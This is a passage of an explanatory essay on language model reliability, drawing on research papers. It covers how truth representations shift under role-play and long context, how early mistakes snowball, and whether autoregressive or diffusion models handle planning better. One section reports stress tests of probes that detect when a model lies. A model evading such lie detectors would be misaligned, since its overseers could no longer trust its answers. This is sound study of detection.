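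The opposite-day test also can't rule out that a direction represents what the speaker believes. Someone playing opposite day still knows the real answers, but the character in the chakras conversation is supposed to mean what it says. Such a direction could therefore pass the test and still flip during the role-play.

### Can the network still tell true from false?

Even if one direction flips, another might still separate true claims from false ones. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues looked for such a direction in three models, including Gemma 3 27B. They told the models to play characters such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They placed both the true answer and the character's answer after the same instruction, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting the character.

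Many existing probes failed. In Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC of a probe that reads the model's activations as it answers "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901, when each answer followed the instruction that had produced it, to 0.328. The researchers' own probe, trained on simple facts, including cases where the instructions demanded the wrong answer, scored 0.976 and never fell below 0.900 in any of the three models. It also made no errors on a separate test with Llama in which a character privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13. So the network keeps a distinction between the facts and what the character believes, at least under a short instruction. The probe performed worst on fictional characters.

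That makes the reversal in the chakras conversation harder to explain, because Lampinen and colleagues had also trained their direction on deliberately wrong answers. A long conversation may affect the network more deeply than a one-line instruction. The newer probe, which reads the marker at the end of the answer instead of the word "Yes" or "No", might also have kept working in that conversation. Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single exchanges and leave longer conversations to future work.

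*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), the closest follow-up on role-play, also found little change. It had models play historical figures and scored false claims that those figures would have accepted, such as the view in Darwin's time that an "aether" carries light. Asking Llama 3.3 70B to play the part, or giving it biographical facts that implied the part, barely moved the scores of these claims towards those of true statements. When the prompt named the part, the scores did shift slightly in the expected direction for all 15 characters, relative to false claims that the figure would have rejected.

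Further training could have a larger effect. The table shows how far training moved false claims up a scale on which the average false statement is at 0 and the average true one is at 1. The last column shows how often the model stood by a false claim when told that many experts disagreed.

| Training given to Llama 3.3 70B | Movement towards true | Stood by the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% |
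| Open Character Training, a more thorough method | 0.12 | 62.3% |
| Harmful advice that causes broad misbehaviour | 0.28 | 56% |

The last row comes from different claims, including denials of historical atrocities, so the comparison is loose. But the changes in behaviour and representation clearly aren't proportional. The more thorough character training made the model defend its claims about as often as the harmful advice did, though its internal representations shifted less than half as much. With the lighter training, the model often withdrew a claim while staying in character, which fits role-play well.

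Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, came to a similar conclusion about false claims presented as facts. On one set of 80 false claims, Qwen3-8B went along with the claim in 30% of responses, but it did so without mentioning that the prompt was the source in only 8% of responses. They also decoded the middle layers with a refined version of the logit lens. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared much more often when the prompt contained a false claim than when it contained no claim.

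They then trained the model on documents about thousands of other false facts, putting a statement of the fact before each document. After training on 10,000 facts, the model asserted new false claims as its own knowledge in 86% of responses to simple questions. In their main trained model, the words for falsehood no longer surfaced more than they did for true claims. So a network can learn to treat whatever the prompt states as true, but this one didn't do so before the extra training.

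Sutradhar and Roger also mention that models act on false facts more often when the facts are written in a narrative style. This hints that storytelling itself has some effect, though a model can act on a claim without representing it as true.

### The direction itself can turn

A probe assumes that the direction for truth stays put, and it often doesn't. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, took the difference between a model's vectors for true and false responses to the same statement, once with a supporting or contrary passage (v_c) and once without (v_n). They measured the angle between the two differences:

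θ = arccos[(v_c · v_n) / (|v_c| |v_n|)]

In four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, the two directions were nearly perpendicular in early layers and much closer in the middle layers, but they never lined up completely. Passages that contradicted the model's memory turned the direction further than passages that agreed with it. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten et al., 2024) found that even irrelevant context considerably changed a sentence's position along such directions.

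The way truth directions form may explain this. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that these directions can arise because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. A direction learned this way helps the model predict whether the next statement will be true or false, so it should respond to the statements around a claim. But this explanation alone predicts that the chakras conversation would make every fact look doubtful, and the model still represented the general facts as true.

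Meanings can also shift in context without any question of truth. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, assigned familiar words to random places on a network, such as a ring, and gave models long lists of words produced by stepping from neighbour to neighbour. A common way to measure whether the network's vectors have adopted this layout is the *Dirichlet energy*,

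E = Σ |hᵢ − hⱼ|²

where the sum runs over neighbouring words i and j. It falls as neighbours become more alike. Park and colleagues found that it fell as the lists grew longer, with a sudden reorganisation once there was enough text. But when the words already had an order, as the days of the week do, the new layout appeared without displacing the old one.

In *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues mixed walks from two different networks and found the layouts of both networks at once, in perpendicular parts of the activation space. A model might represent a story's version of the world alongside the ordinary one in the same way. But the new representation may be of limited use, since *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that models often can't apply such layouts flexibly to another task.

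We do not yet know whether the factuality direction affects what a model says. Lampinen and colleagues measured it after the answer was in place, so they couldn't test whether it had caused the answer, and they note that the question itself might have changed the role. They also steered Gemma just before the answer, using a different direction that normally pushes it towards "yes". This steering pushed Gemma towards "no" after the chakras conversation, but worked much as usual after the consciousness conversation.

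### Opinions that drift

Long contexts can also change a model's answers when nobody has given it a character to play. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked again. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. When another model used persuasive techniques on it, GPT-5 changed its position in 72.7% of cases.

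Reading had a smaller effect. After reading texts of up to 80,000 words by political and historical figures, the six models changed between 6.7% (GPT-OSS-120B) and 27.2% (Grok 4) of their positions on political questions. When they searched for material themselves, they changed between 1.7% and 10.8%.

The researchers also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool implied a position, as choosing a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism. These choices also shifted, but not always by the same amount as the models' stated positions. After doing its own research, GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its stated positions and 9.9% of its choices. Under persuasion, stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, while choices kept changing as the conversation went on.

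Some of these shifts may be reasonable, since a good argument about a moral dilemma should have some influence. Bayesian accounts treat such shifts as updates on the evidence in the context. The results from reading are the hardest to explain as role-play, because the model had only read a text and had no role to continue. But Geng and colleagues measured answers and choices, not activations, so a model that had temporarily adopted an author's standpoint would look the same as one that had been persuaded.

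## Why can one early mistake spread through an answer?

In 2023, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not a prime number and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. But 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. When researchers asked GPT-4 in a new conversation whether 13 was a factor, it seemed able to tell that it wasn't. The mistake probably started with the first word of its answer, "No", because the explanation that followed then had to include a factor.

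A model's output becomes part of its context, so a mistake works much like a premise in a story, except that no user asked for it. Later steps may follow correctly from the mistake, as when someone adds the right amounts to a wrong subtotal. The mistake may also make new ones more likely, as when the word "No" seems to have led to a false multiplication.

The example comes from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), which tested models on 1,500 yes/no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time, before writing any reasoning, and got only 16.6% of the questions right. Yet when asked separately about the false claims in its explanations, it recognised 87.03% of them as false. Zhang and colleagues later reported 94% for an open model, LLaMA2-70B-chat. These recognition rates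 may overstate how well the models detect errors, because every claim they checked was false, and a model that tended to answer "no" would also have scored well.

Asking the models to reason step by step greatly reduced their error rates, to zero on the senator questions, at most 10% on the prime questions and at most 30% on the flight questions. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers again included a claim that it could recognise as false. Reasoning first prevents a premature "No", but a mistake in the reasoning can spread in the same way.

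### Trained on human text, used on its own

During pretraining, a model predicts the next word of a text that somebody else wrote. Even if it predicts badly, its next prediction is still based on the original text. When the model writes an answer, its own words become part of the context. This mismatch between training and use is called *exposure bias*. One odd word may leave the model with a text unlike those it trained on, which would make another odd word more likely.

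Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, measured this by having GPT-2 continue passages from Wikipedia. Suppose the model's average error per token is ε when it reads human text. Its total error R over T tokens of its own text should then satisfy

Tε ≤ R ≤ T²ε

Total error is at its lower limit if the model does as well on its own text as on human text, and at its upper limit if every error ruins everything after it. Arora and colleagues found that total error grew faster than length, and describe the growth as nearly quadratic. But for a text of 512 tokens, the upper limit is 512 times the lower one, and GPT-2's total was only about 61% above the lower limit when it always chose the most probable token, and 39% above it with ordinary random sampling. Always choosing the most probable token also produced very repetitive text, so repetition may explain some of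 the excess.

Theory doesn't settle how serious the problem has to be. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) argues that the growth of errors probably comes from imperfect learning and is not a fundamental limit of next-token prediction. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) adds that ordinary training can avoid the growth entirely if some setting of the weights fits the data exactly. If none does, which is surely the case for human writing, there is a limit to how much any efficient training method can help.

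### Are long answers doomed?

The best-known argument that errors must ruin long answers comes from Yann LeCun, then at Meta. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, supposes that each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With a 1% error rate per token, a 100-token answer is entirely correct about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about 0.004%. The slides call such models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, LeCun was still making the argument in September 2025.

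*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun has also called independence a strong assumption.

But independence matters less than it might seem. By the chain rule, the chance of no errors at all is exactly

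P(no errors) = ∏ₜ (1 − eₜ)

where eₜ is the chance of an error at token t if there have been none before. This holds whether or not errors are independent, and nothing that happens after the first error affects it. So if errors tend to cause more errors, a 1% average rate is less damaging than LeCun's formula implies. For example, if errors always came in bursts of ten, a 1% average would mean roughly one burst in every ten 100-token answers, and about 90% of the answers would have no errors.

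The argument depends mainly on the assumption that errors are irreversible. Suppose a model writes that 13 × 745 = 9677, corrects the product to 9685, and then concludes that 9677 is prime. If that counts as a correct answer, the mistake never took the text outside the set of correct answers. Then e has to be the rate of mistakes that the model never corrects, which could be far lower than the rate of all mistakes.

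In an early reply in *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs Are Doomed*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one participant argued that written reasoning can go wrong and then recover. Another objected that models learn to recover only from the kinds of mistakes they have seen people recover from. The internet is full of small grammatical errors followed by good grammar, but it contains much less of the messy thinking behind scientific papers.

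Miranda suggests testing a model of recovery in which the text is either on track or off track. If on-track text goes off track with probability e at each step, and off-track text returns with probability r, the chance of being on track settles at r / (e + r) as the text gets longer. With e at 1% and r at 10%, that is about 91%.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, instead question whether the error rate is the same for every token. They distinguish k *key tokens*, where the model makes a real decision, from the rest, which grammar and the earlier text largely determine:

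P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If five key tokens each have a 1% chance of being wrong and 95 others each have a 0.01% chance, the chance that all 100 are right is about 94%, compared with 37% if every token had a 1% chance of being wrong. But with the same proportion of key tokens, it falls to 55% for 1,000 tokens. The more optimistic part of the argument therefore depends on a further conjecture, that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text.

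There is little evidence for that conjecture. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a finding that about 9% of tokens depend strongly on distant context, and that a model's success at predicting those tokens correlates with its performance on long tasks. This supports the idea that some tokens matter more than others, but if the share stays at 9%, the number of key tokens grows in proportion to length. They also cite a method that samples several answers to a problem and keeps the most common one, which raised accuracy on school mathematics by 17.9 percentage points. That suggests wrong answers contain errors in different places, but it doesn't show how many key tokens there are. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together.

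Some current systems make errors on fewer than 1% of steps. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model computed an MD5 checksum through 196 tool calls, each depending on earlier ones. A single wrong bit would normally spoil the result, so with a 1% error rate per call, the model would have succeeded only 14% of the time.

### Keeping a running total

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models fail at long tasks because they plan badly or because they make mistakes while carrying out a plan. Its task requires no planning and no remembered facts. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn the user gives a word, and the model adds its number to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −40, the totals are 12 and then −28.

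Most of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If its error rate were constant, it would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result, far above the rate on the first turn.

So the models must have been making new mistakes more often. Old mistakes carried forward didn't add to the error rate, because Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong.

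Accuracy could have fallen because the text was getting longer or because it contained more errors. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, including a chosen share of wrong ones, and measured accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy was somewhat lower than on the first turn even when all the earlier answers were correct, so length does have an effect. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call *self-conditioning*.

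Larger models were much more accurate over many turns. With a correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect on turn 100, but they still did worse when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets models learn from examples. If a model can learn to flip labels from a prompt full of film reviews with flipped labels, it can also learn to give wrong totals from a conversation full of them. Larger models are better at picking up such patterns, so there is no reason to expect size alone to solve the problem.

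They tried three remedies:

- *Reasoning.* When Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, their accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't mention the earlier answers, so they probably worked out the total afresh and never noticed the errors. Asking models without reasoning training to write a chain of thought did not remove the effect.
- *Self-checking.* Telling models to recheck their previous total helped Gemma 3 at first, but the checks filled up its context window and its accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.
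- *A shorter context.* Gemma 3 12B did better when it could see only the most recent turns. This works because the last total contains everything the model needs from the past. It would be a poor way to write a detective story.

Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add up 432. By LeCun's formula, GPT-5's result implies about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. Both models are now well behind the best.

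The running-total task is artificial, so Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed attempts at more realistic tasks, such as shopping on a website. They judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. This estimate is rough because it is often unclear which step was the mistake.

### Carrying a wrong number forward

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows what happens when a model follows a rule correctly but starts from a wrong number. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, processed 400 records one at a time. For each record, it had to update a count, copy a code and add two numbers, or report a duplicate if it had seen the code before.

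Serval scored these parts separately. Over 20 runs, the count was never wrong, and errors in copying and adding rose only slightly, if at all. The error rate for spotting duplicates rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. It also rose when Serval counted only steps with no earlier mistake of any kind, which suggests that self-conditioning doesn't fully explain the late failures. But that check found only five late errors on each of two machines.

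Serval then altered one of the model's earlier answers so that the count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept adding one to the wrong number. It could have recounted the records, which were still in its context. By Sinha and colleagues' scoring it made no further mistakes, because it was applying the right rule to a false premise. (The task did ask it to keep a running count, so continuing from the last number was a natural thing to do.)

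When a reminder of the true count came before every message, the model returned to that count within two steps in every run. A single reminder was much less reliable. Serval tested a single reminder in a version where irrelevant text before each message disrupted the count. Of the 15 runs in which the count went wrong, four recovered and stayed correct to the end, and five never recovered.

### Invented facts, code and poems

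Invented facts can also lead to more invented facts. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the claims in long answers from Qwen3 models. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. This pattern doesn't explain why a model invents the first fact, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute to training that rewards guessing.

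Chakrabarti's figures suggest that bigger models are more reliable, although Chakrabarti concludes the opposite. After a supported claim, the chance that the next one was unsupported fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the larger one. Multiplying these percentages by the ratios gives the chance after an unsupported claim, which fell from about 80% to 50%. The larger model did better in both cases but improved less after an unsupported claim.

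Hard topics would also produce runs of false claims, even if no mistake led to another. Chakrabarti partly deals with this by looking only at answers that mix supported and unsupported claims. In another experiment, a stronger model helped choose the words between one unsupported claim and the next, which prevented 21% to 60% of the second claims. This is better evidence that the text after one mistake contributes to the next mistake.

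How far a mistake spreads may also depend on the kind of text. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, measures the link between two tokens by how much knowing one helps predict the other, given the prompt and the rest of the text. In code, the strong links are mostly local, such as those between matching brackets. In a poem or a story, they can run through the whole text. Majumdar argues that mistakes should therefore stay local in code but spread in creative writing. An outside checker should also help more with code, because the quality of a line in a poem can depend on lines that haven't been written yet.

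The mathematics doesn't establish that spreading errors reduce reliability faster in densely linked text than in code. Majumdar proves that reliability falls no faster than some exponential rate in code, and at least as fast as some exponential rate in densely linked text, so both could decline at the same rate. The proof also assumes, rather than shows, that later words never undo an error. Code has long-range links too, since one wrong function name can break a whole program.

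### Can models catch their own mistakes?

A current reasoning model would presumably get 9677 right, because it works through the problem before answering and can revise its work along the way. But *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) reports that even reasoning models typically carry an early mistake, such as a wrong sign, through to the end.

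A right answer doesn't prove that the model caught the mistake. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) altered one step in a model's chain of thought and made the model continue from there. Sometimes the model corrected the step, sometimes it reached the right answer without using it, and sometimes it carried the error through to a wrong answer. In the last case, more of the words planted in the altered step reappeared later, which suggests that the model was building on them.

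*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) trains models to recover from mistakes by starting them partway through failed attempts. This also reduces exposure bias, because the model trains on the kind of flawed text it will later have to continue.

Agents that use tools have another advantage, because feedback from their environment can reveal mistakes. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival game, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, such as trying to build on an invalid site. They did worse on long projects when they forgot a detail and received no warning. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 56.8% of later errors, and 76.0% when the later error was of the same type. They may have learned from the first recovery, or some types of error may be easier to fix.

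Small models can repeat a mistake even when an error message follows it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models on failed tool calls. When the context included the failed call and its error message, the models repeated the call word for word in 19% of cases, although they had never chosen it beforehand. Most of the effect came from the presence of the call itself, and the error message did little to counteract it.

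Mistakes can also become harder to spot as they spread. *The Hallucination Snowball* describes an experiment that planted 346 false claims at the start of a chain of four agents writing financial analysis. The agents turned the false figures into calculations and then into prose. GPT-4o detected 72.0% of the planted errors at the first stage but only 50.9% at the last, and 23.7% reached the final output undetected.

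## How far is the architecture to blame?

People often blame mistakes like these on language models being autoregressive. Elkins (2026), in *The AI-Fiction Paradox*, for example, argues that models struggle with long fiction partly because they commit to their prose one piece at a time, while a good plot has to surprise readers and then seem inevitable in hindsight. But "autoregressive" can refer to at least four features of a typical model, and each could explain a different failure:

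- *Left-to-right factorisation.* The model predicts each token from the ones before it. That could cause trouble when the easiest place to start is the middle or the end, as in a Sudoku.
- *Next-token training.* During training, the model always sees the correct text so far. It could therefore learn to continue a plan without learning to make one.
- *Fixed computation per token.* Every token passes through the same number of layers, however hard the question is. That could explain bad snap answers, such as GPT-4's "No" when asked whether 9677 is prime.
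- *No deletion.* The model can't take back a token. That could explain why GPT-4 went on to give a false factor of 9677.

### The chain rule excludes nothing

Left-to-right factorisation doesn't rule out any kind of text. As Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, the chain rule applies to every probability distribution over sequences. Suppose novelists always choose the ending first. Their openings still follow some distribution, as do their endings given those openings. A perfect next-token predictor would therefore write novels as well planned as theirs.

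This requires a perfect predictor. In the Minesweeper row with cells A, B and C, the probability of a mine at A is a sum over the two legal layouts. A full board can have an enormous number of legal layouts, and a model that fills it in from the top left has to account for all of them before it writes the first cell. So left-to-right order can make the first token very hard to compute. How much this matters depends on what the network can compute and what it learns in training.

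### What a network cannot compute in one pass

Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and then swaps pairs of cups many times. You can follow the ball by updating its position after each swap. A transformer that has to answer immediately can't do that, because it processes the whole list of swaps in a fixed number of layers. With 40 layers, it has 40 rounds to combine information, however many swaps there are.

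As a result, a transformer without intermediate steps can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, according to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023). If some widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are true, this class doesn't include tracking the ball, or working out whether you can get from one place to another through a network of one-way streets. No setting of the weights would then let a single transformer solve these problems for inputs of every length.

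A chain of thought gets around the limit by using the text as memory. The model can write down the ball's position after each swap, and each new position depends only on the previous one and the next swap. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps for an input of n tokens:

| Intermediate steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more, and still not the one-way streets |
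| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the cups |
| Any power of n | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The proofs assume slightly idealised transformers. They also concern what some setting of the weights could do, and training may not find that setting.

These limits help explain why reasoning before answering makes such a difference to questions like the one about 9677, but they don't explain belief bias in syllogisms well. An argument with two premises about three categories needs very few steps, and a shortage of computation doesn't explain why errors favour believable conclusions. A network that runs short may guess an answer that takes little computation, but something else, presumably the training text, has to make the believable answer easy to produce.

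### A shortcut in path-finding

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that next-token training can fail even when the network is capable of the task. Their example is a star-shaped graph, with several arms leading out from a centre. One arm might run 5, 12, 7, 60 and another 5, 31, 44, 18. The prompt lists the links in random order and names the centre (5) and the goal (18). The model has to write the path between them, which is 5, 31, 44, 18.

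The only hard part is choosing 31 over 12, which requires tracing the path back from 18. But in training the model sees the correct path so far when it predicts each token. Once it has seen 31, it can look up the link that starts with 31 to get 44, then get 18 the same way. After it has learned this shortcut, it can learn to plan only from the first step, which it gets right only if every backward lookup is right. If each of five lookups has ten candidate operations, the model has to find one combination out of 100,000, and it gets no credit for a partly correct one.

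Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 examples: a small transformer, GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. All three did no better than picking an arm at random. When given a random first step, the models almost always followed that arm to its end, except on graphs with many arms.

Training the models to write the path backwards greatly improved their performance. They still predicted one token at a time, so neither left-to-right generation nor a lack of layers can be the whole explanation. Hiding the correct path during training also worked on some of the easier graphs, because the models could no longer use the shortcut.

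In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, however, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) gave autoregressive models up to 50 million examples, 250 times as many, and also trained them to predict the description of the graph. The models then became nearly perfect in most settings.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that the same problem could affect stories. A novel might present a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution that depends on the backstory. The writer has to plan the backstory before writing the conflict, but a model in training sees both before it predicts the resolution. It might therefore learn to write a resolution from a given backstory without learning to plan the backstory. They haven't tested this, and a result on star-shaped graphs may not carry over to novels.

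Some evidence suggests that next-token predictors plan ahead, at least over short distances. Elkins describes work at Anthropic on a model writing rhyming couplets. The model picked candidate rhymes before starting a line, and when the researchers replaced the planned word, it wrote a different line that led to the new word. Elkins notes that this planning covers a line or two, not a chapter.

Elkins also cites a test in which models judged claims about whole novels. Their accuracy averaged 59.8% when a single sentence could settle the claim and 41.6% when the claim depended on the whole book. Models write very little in such a test, so committing to prose too early can't explain that result.

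### Filling in the blanks in any order

Researchers can use *diffusion language models* to test how much left-to-right writing matters. The most common kind starts with a row of blanks and fills in a few at a time, in any order. In training, it learns to restore tokens that the developers have hidden at random.

Trainin and colleagues made the closest comparison of autoregressive and diffusion models on path-finding. They used the same basic network and kind of data for both, and changed only what diffusion requires. As the graphs grew, the autoregressive models needed far more examples than the diffusion models. The diffusion models had learned to start at the goal and fill in the path backwards, so they never faced the hard choice at the centre. When the researchers changed the task so that both types had to make the same kind of step, the gap disappeared.

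Trainin and colleagues therefore don't conclude that diffusion models are better at looking ahead. The models used a shortcut that avoids looking ahead, and it may not exist in problems that are equally confusing from both ends. The shortcut also depends on filling in few positions at a time. On a path of 20 nodes, a diffusion model got 99.96% of positions right when it filled in one at a time, but 75.6% with four at a time and 35.6% with eight.

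### Sudoku

Sudoku is a popular test of writing order because some cells are much easier to fill in than others. *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (Kim, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared small models trained only on puzzles. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved. The hard puzzles need techniques that the training puzzles didn't.

| Model | Parameters | Order | Ordinary | Hard |
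|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 42 million | No information about order | 9.73 | – |
| Autoregressive | 42 million | Trained with a good order for each puzzle | 87.18 | 32.57 |
| Diffusion | 6 million | Random | 6.88 | 3.62 |
| Diffusion | 6 million | Cell with the most probable digit first | 18.51 | 9.44 |
| Diffusion | 6 million | Cell with the largest gap between its top two digits first | 89.49 | 49.88 |

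The order mattered far more than the type of model. Information about order raised the autoregressive model's score from 10% to 87%, and the diffusion model's score rose from 7% to 89% with no further training. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports that autoregressive models with 22, 67 and 134 million parameters all scored 0%, and attributes this to a structural deficiency that more parameters can't fix. The gains from order undercut that conclusion, because a better order might have prevented much of the failure.

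Diffusion models still have an advantage here. Kim and colleagues' model chose its own order for filling in the cells, while the autoregressive one needed training examples that supplied the order. The diffusion model also did better on the hard puzzles with a seventh of the parameters, and *Hierarchical Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports 72.41% on hard puzzles for a newer model of the same size. But none of these autoregressive models was a general reasoning model, which could work out the cells in any order in its chain of thought before writing the grid.

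Sudoku scores from different papers are hard to compare. *Spherical Brownian Diffusion for Language Modeling* (2026) lists 83.36% on hard puzzles for its diffusion model and 1.0% for an autoregressive one, but the second figure comes from earlier published work. Kim and colleagues note that the method that scored 18.51% on their puzzles had reached 100% on another paper's puzzles, with a diffusion model of the same size.

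Training makes a large difference to how well larger models solve Sudokus. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) collects results in which LLaDA, a diffusion model with eight billion parameters, solved 27.7% of Sudokus in its standard version and 94.0% after further training. In Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), a diffusion model with about 25 billion parameters solved none before it was trained on Sudoku and 84.4% afterwards.

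That 0% seems to conflict with Trainin and colleagues' finding that the same model beat several autoregressive ones on Sudoku without special training. Their puzzles were probably smaller, since they limited another diffusion model in the same test to 24 output tokens, which is unlikely to be enough for the 81 cells of a standard grid.

We would learn little about language even from a perfect score. *Constraints Are Graphs, Not Chains* (2026) points out that a Sudoku's rules and clues determine its solution, so a program that enforces them scores 100% without a language model.

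### Diffusion models on ordinary tasks

On most other tasks, diffusion models do worse than autoregressive models. In *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Zhong, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested eight diffusion models on 58 benchmarks and found that they trailed autoregressive models of similar size. They argue that this is mainly because a diffusion model chooses the tokens it fills in at the same step independently of each other.

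The Minesweeper row shows the problem. Suppose the two legal layouts, a mine at B or mines at A and C, are equally likely. Each cell then has a 50% chance of holding a mine. A model that fills in all three cells at once, using exactly those probabilities, produces a legal layout only a quarter of the time. A model that fills in A first and takes it into account can always get the rest right. Zhong and colleagues give a lower limit on this kind of error:

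C = Σᵢ H(yᵢ | X) − H(Y | X)

H is entropy (a measure of uncertainty), X is the context, and Y is the group of tokens yᵢ filled in together. In the example, the three cells have one bit of uncertainty each but only one bit jointly, so C is 3 − 1 = 2 bits. C would be zero if the cells were independent.

Diffusion models also tend to write reasoning from left to right, so the order seems to suit language, even if it doesn't suit Sudoku. Zhong and colleagues measured the order with a score that is 1 for strictly left to right and about 0 for no consistent direction. Within each block of text, a diffusion model with 100 billion parameters scored above 0.8 on mathematics, reasoning and code. Kim and colleagues found that their diffusion model predicted ordinary text better from left to right than in random order.

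DiffusionGemma allows an unusually close comparison at a larger size. Google DeepMind made it by further training Gemma 4, an autoregressive model, and DiffusionGemma can still generate text from left to right. The last two columns of the table use the same weights.

| Test | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma, left to right | DiffusionGemma, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 |
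| GPQA Diamond (science) | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| BigBench Extra Hard (reasoning) | 64.8 | 59.1 | 47.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |

A model trained for diffusion did better when it went back to writing from left to right. But this isn't a fair test of what diffusion could achieve, because Google DeepMind used less than a tenth of Gemma's training budget for the conversion and aimed for speed. The diffusion version writes nearly five times as fast as Gemma 4, but its answers are shorter, which leaves less room for reasoning.

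### Taking back a mistake

Some diffusion models, including DiffusionGemma, can also change tokens they have already written. Google DeepMind asked DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 to solve 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² and to give the answer before the reasoning. Gemma 4 first answered −1, then reached −25 in its reasoning and had to add a correction. DiffusionGemma also started with −1, but changed it to −15 and then to −25 as it developed the reasoning below, so the mistake did not appear in its final output.

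This is one hand-picked example, and both models had their longer reasoning turned off. With it on, Gemma 4 could have done the sum before answering. DiffusionGemma can also revise only the block of 256 tokens it is working on, so a mistake left on the first page of a story would be as permanent as in any other model.

There is some evidence from puzzles that letting a model redo parts of its answer helps. In *Binary Discrete Diffusion* (2026), a new sampling method raised the share of Sudokus solved from 70.3% to 80.8% for one type of diffusion model and from 76.7% to 94.8% for another. The method apparently scrambles some of the filled cells so that the model can try them again.

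### A machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

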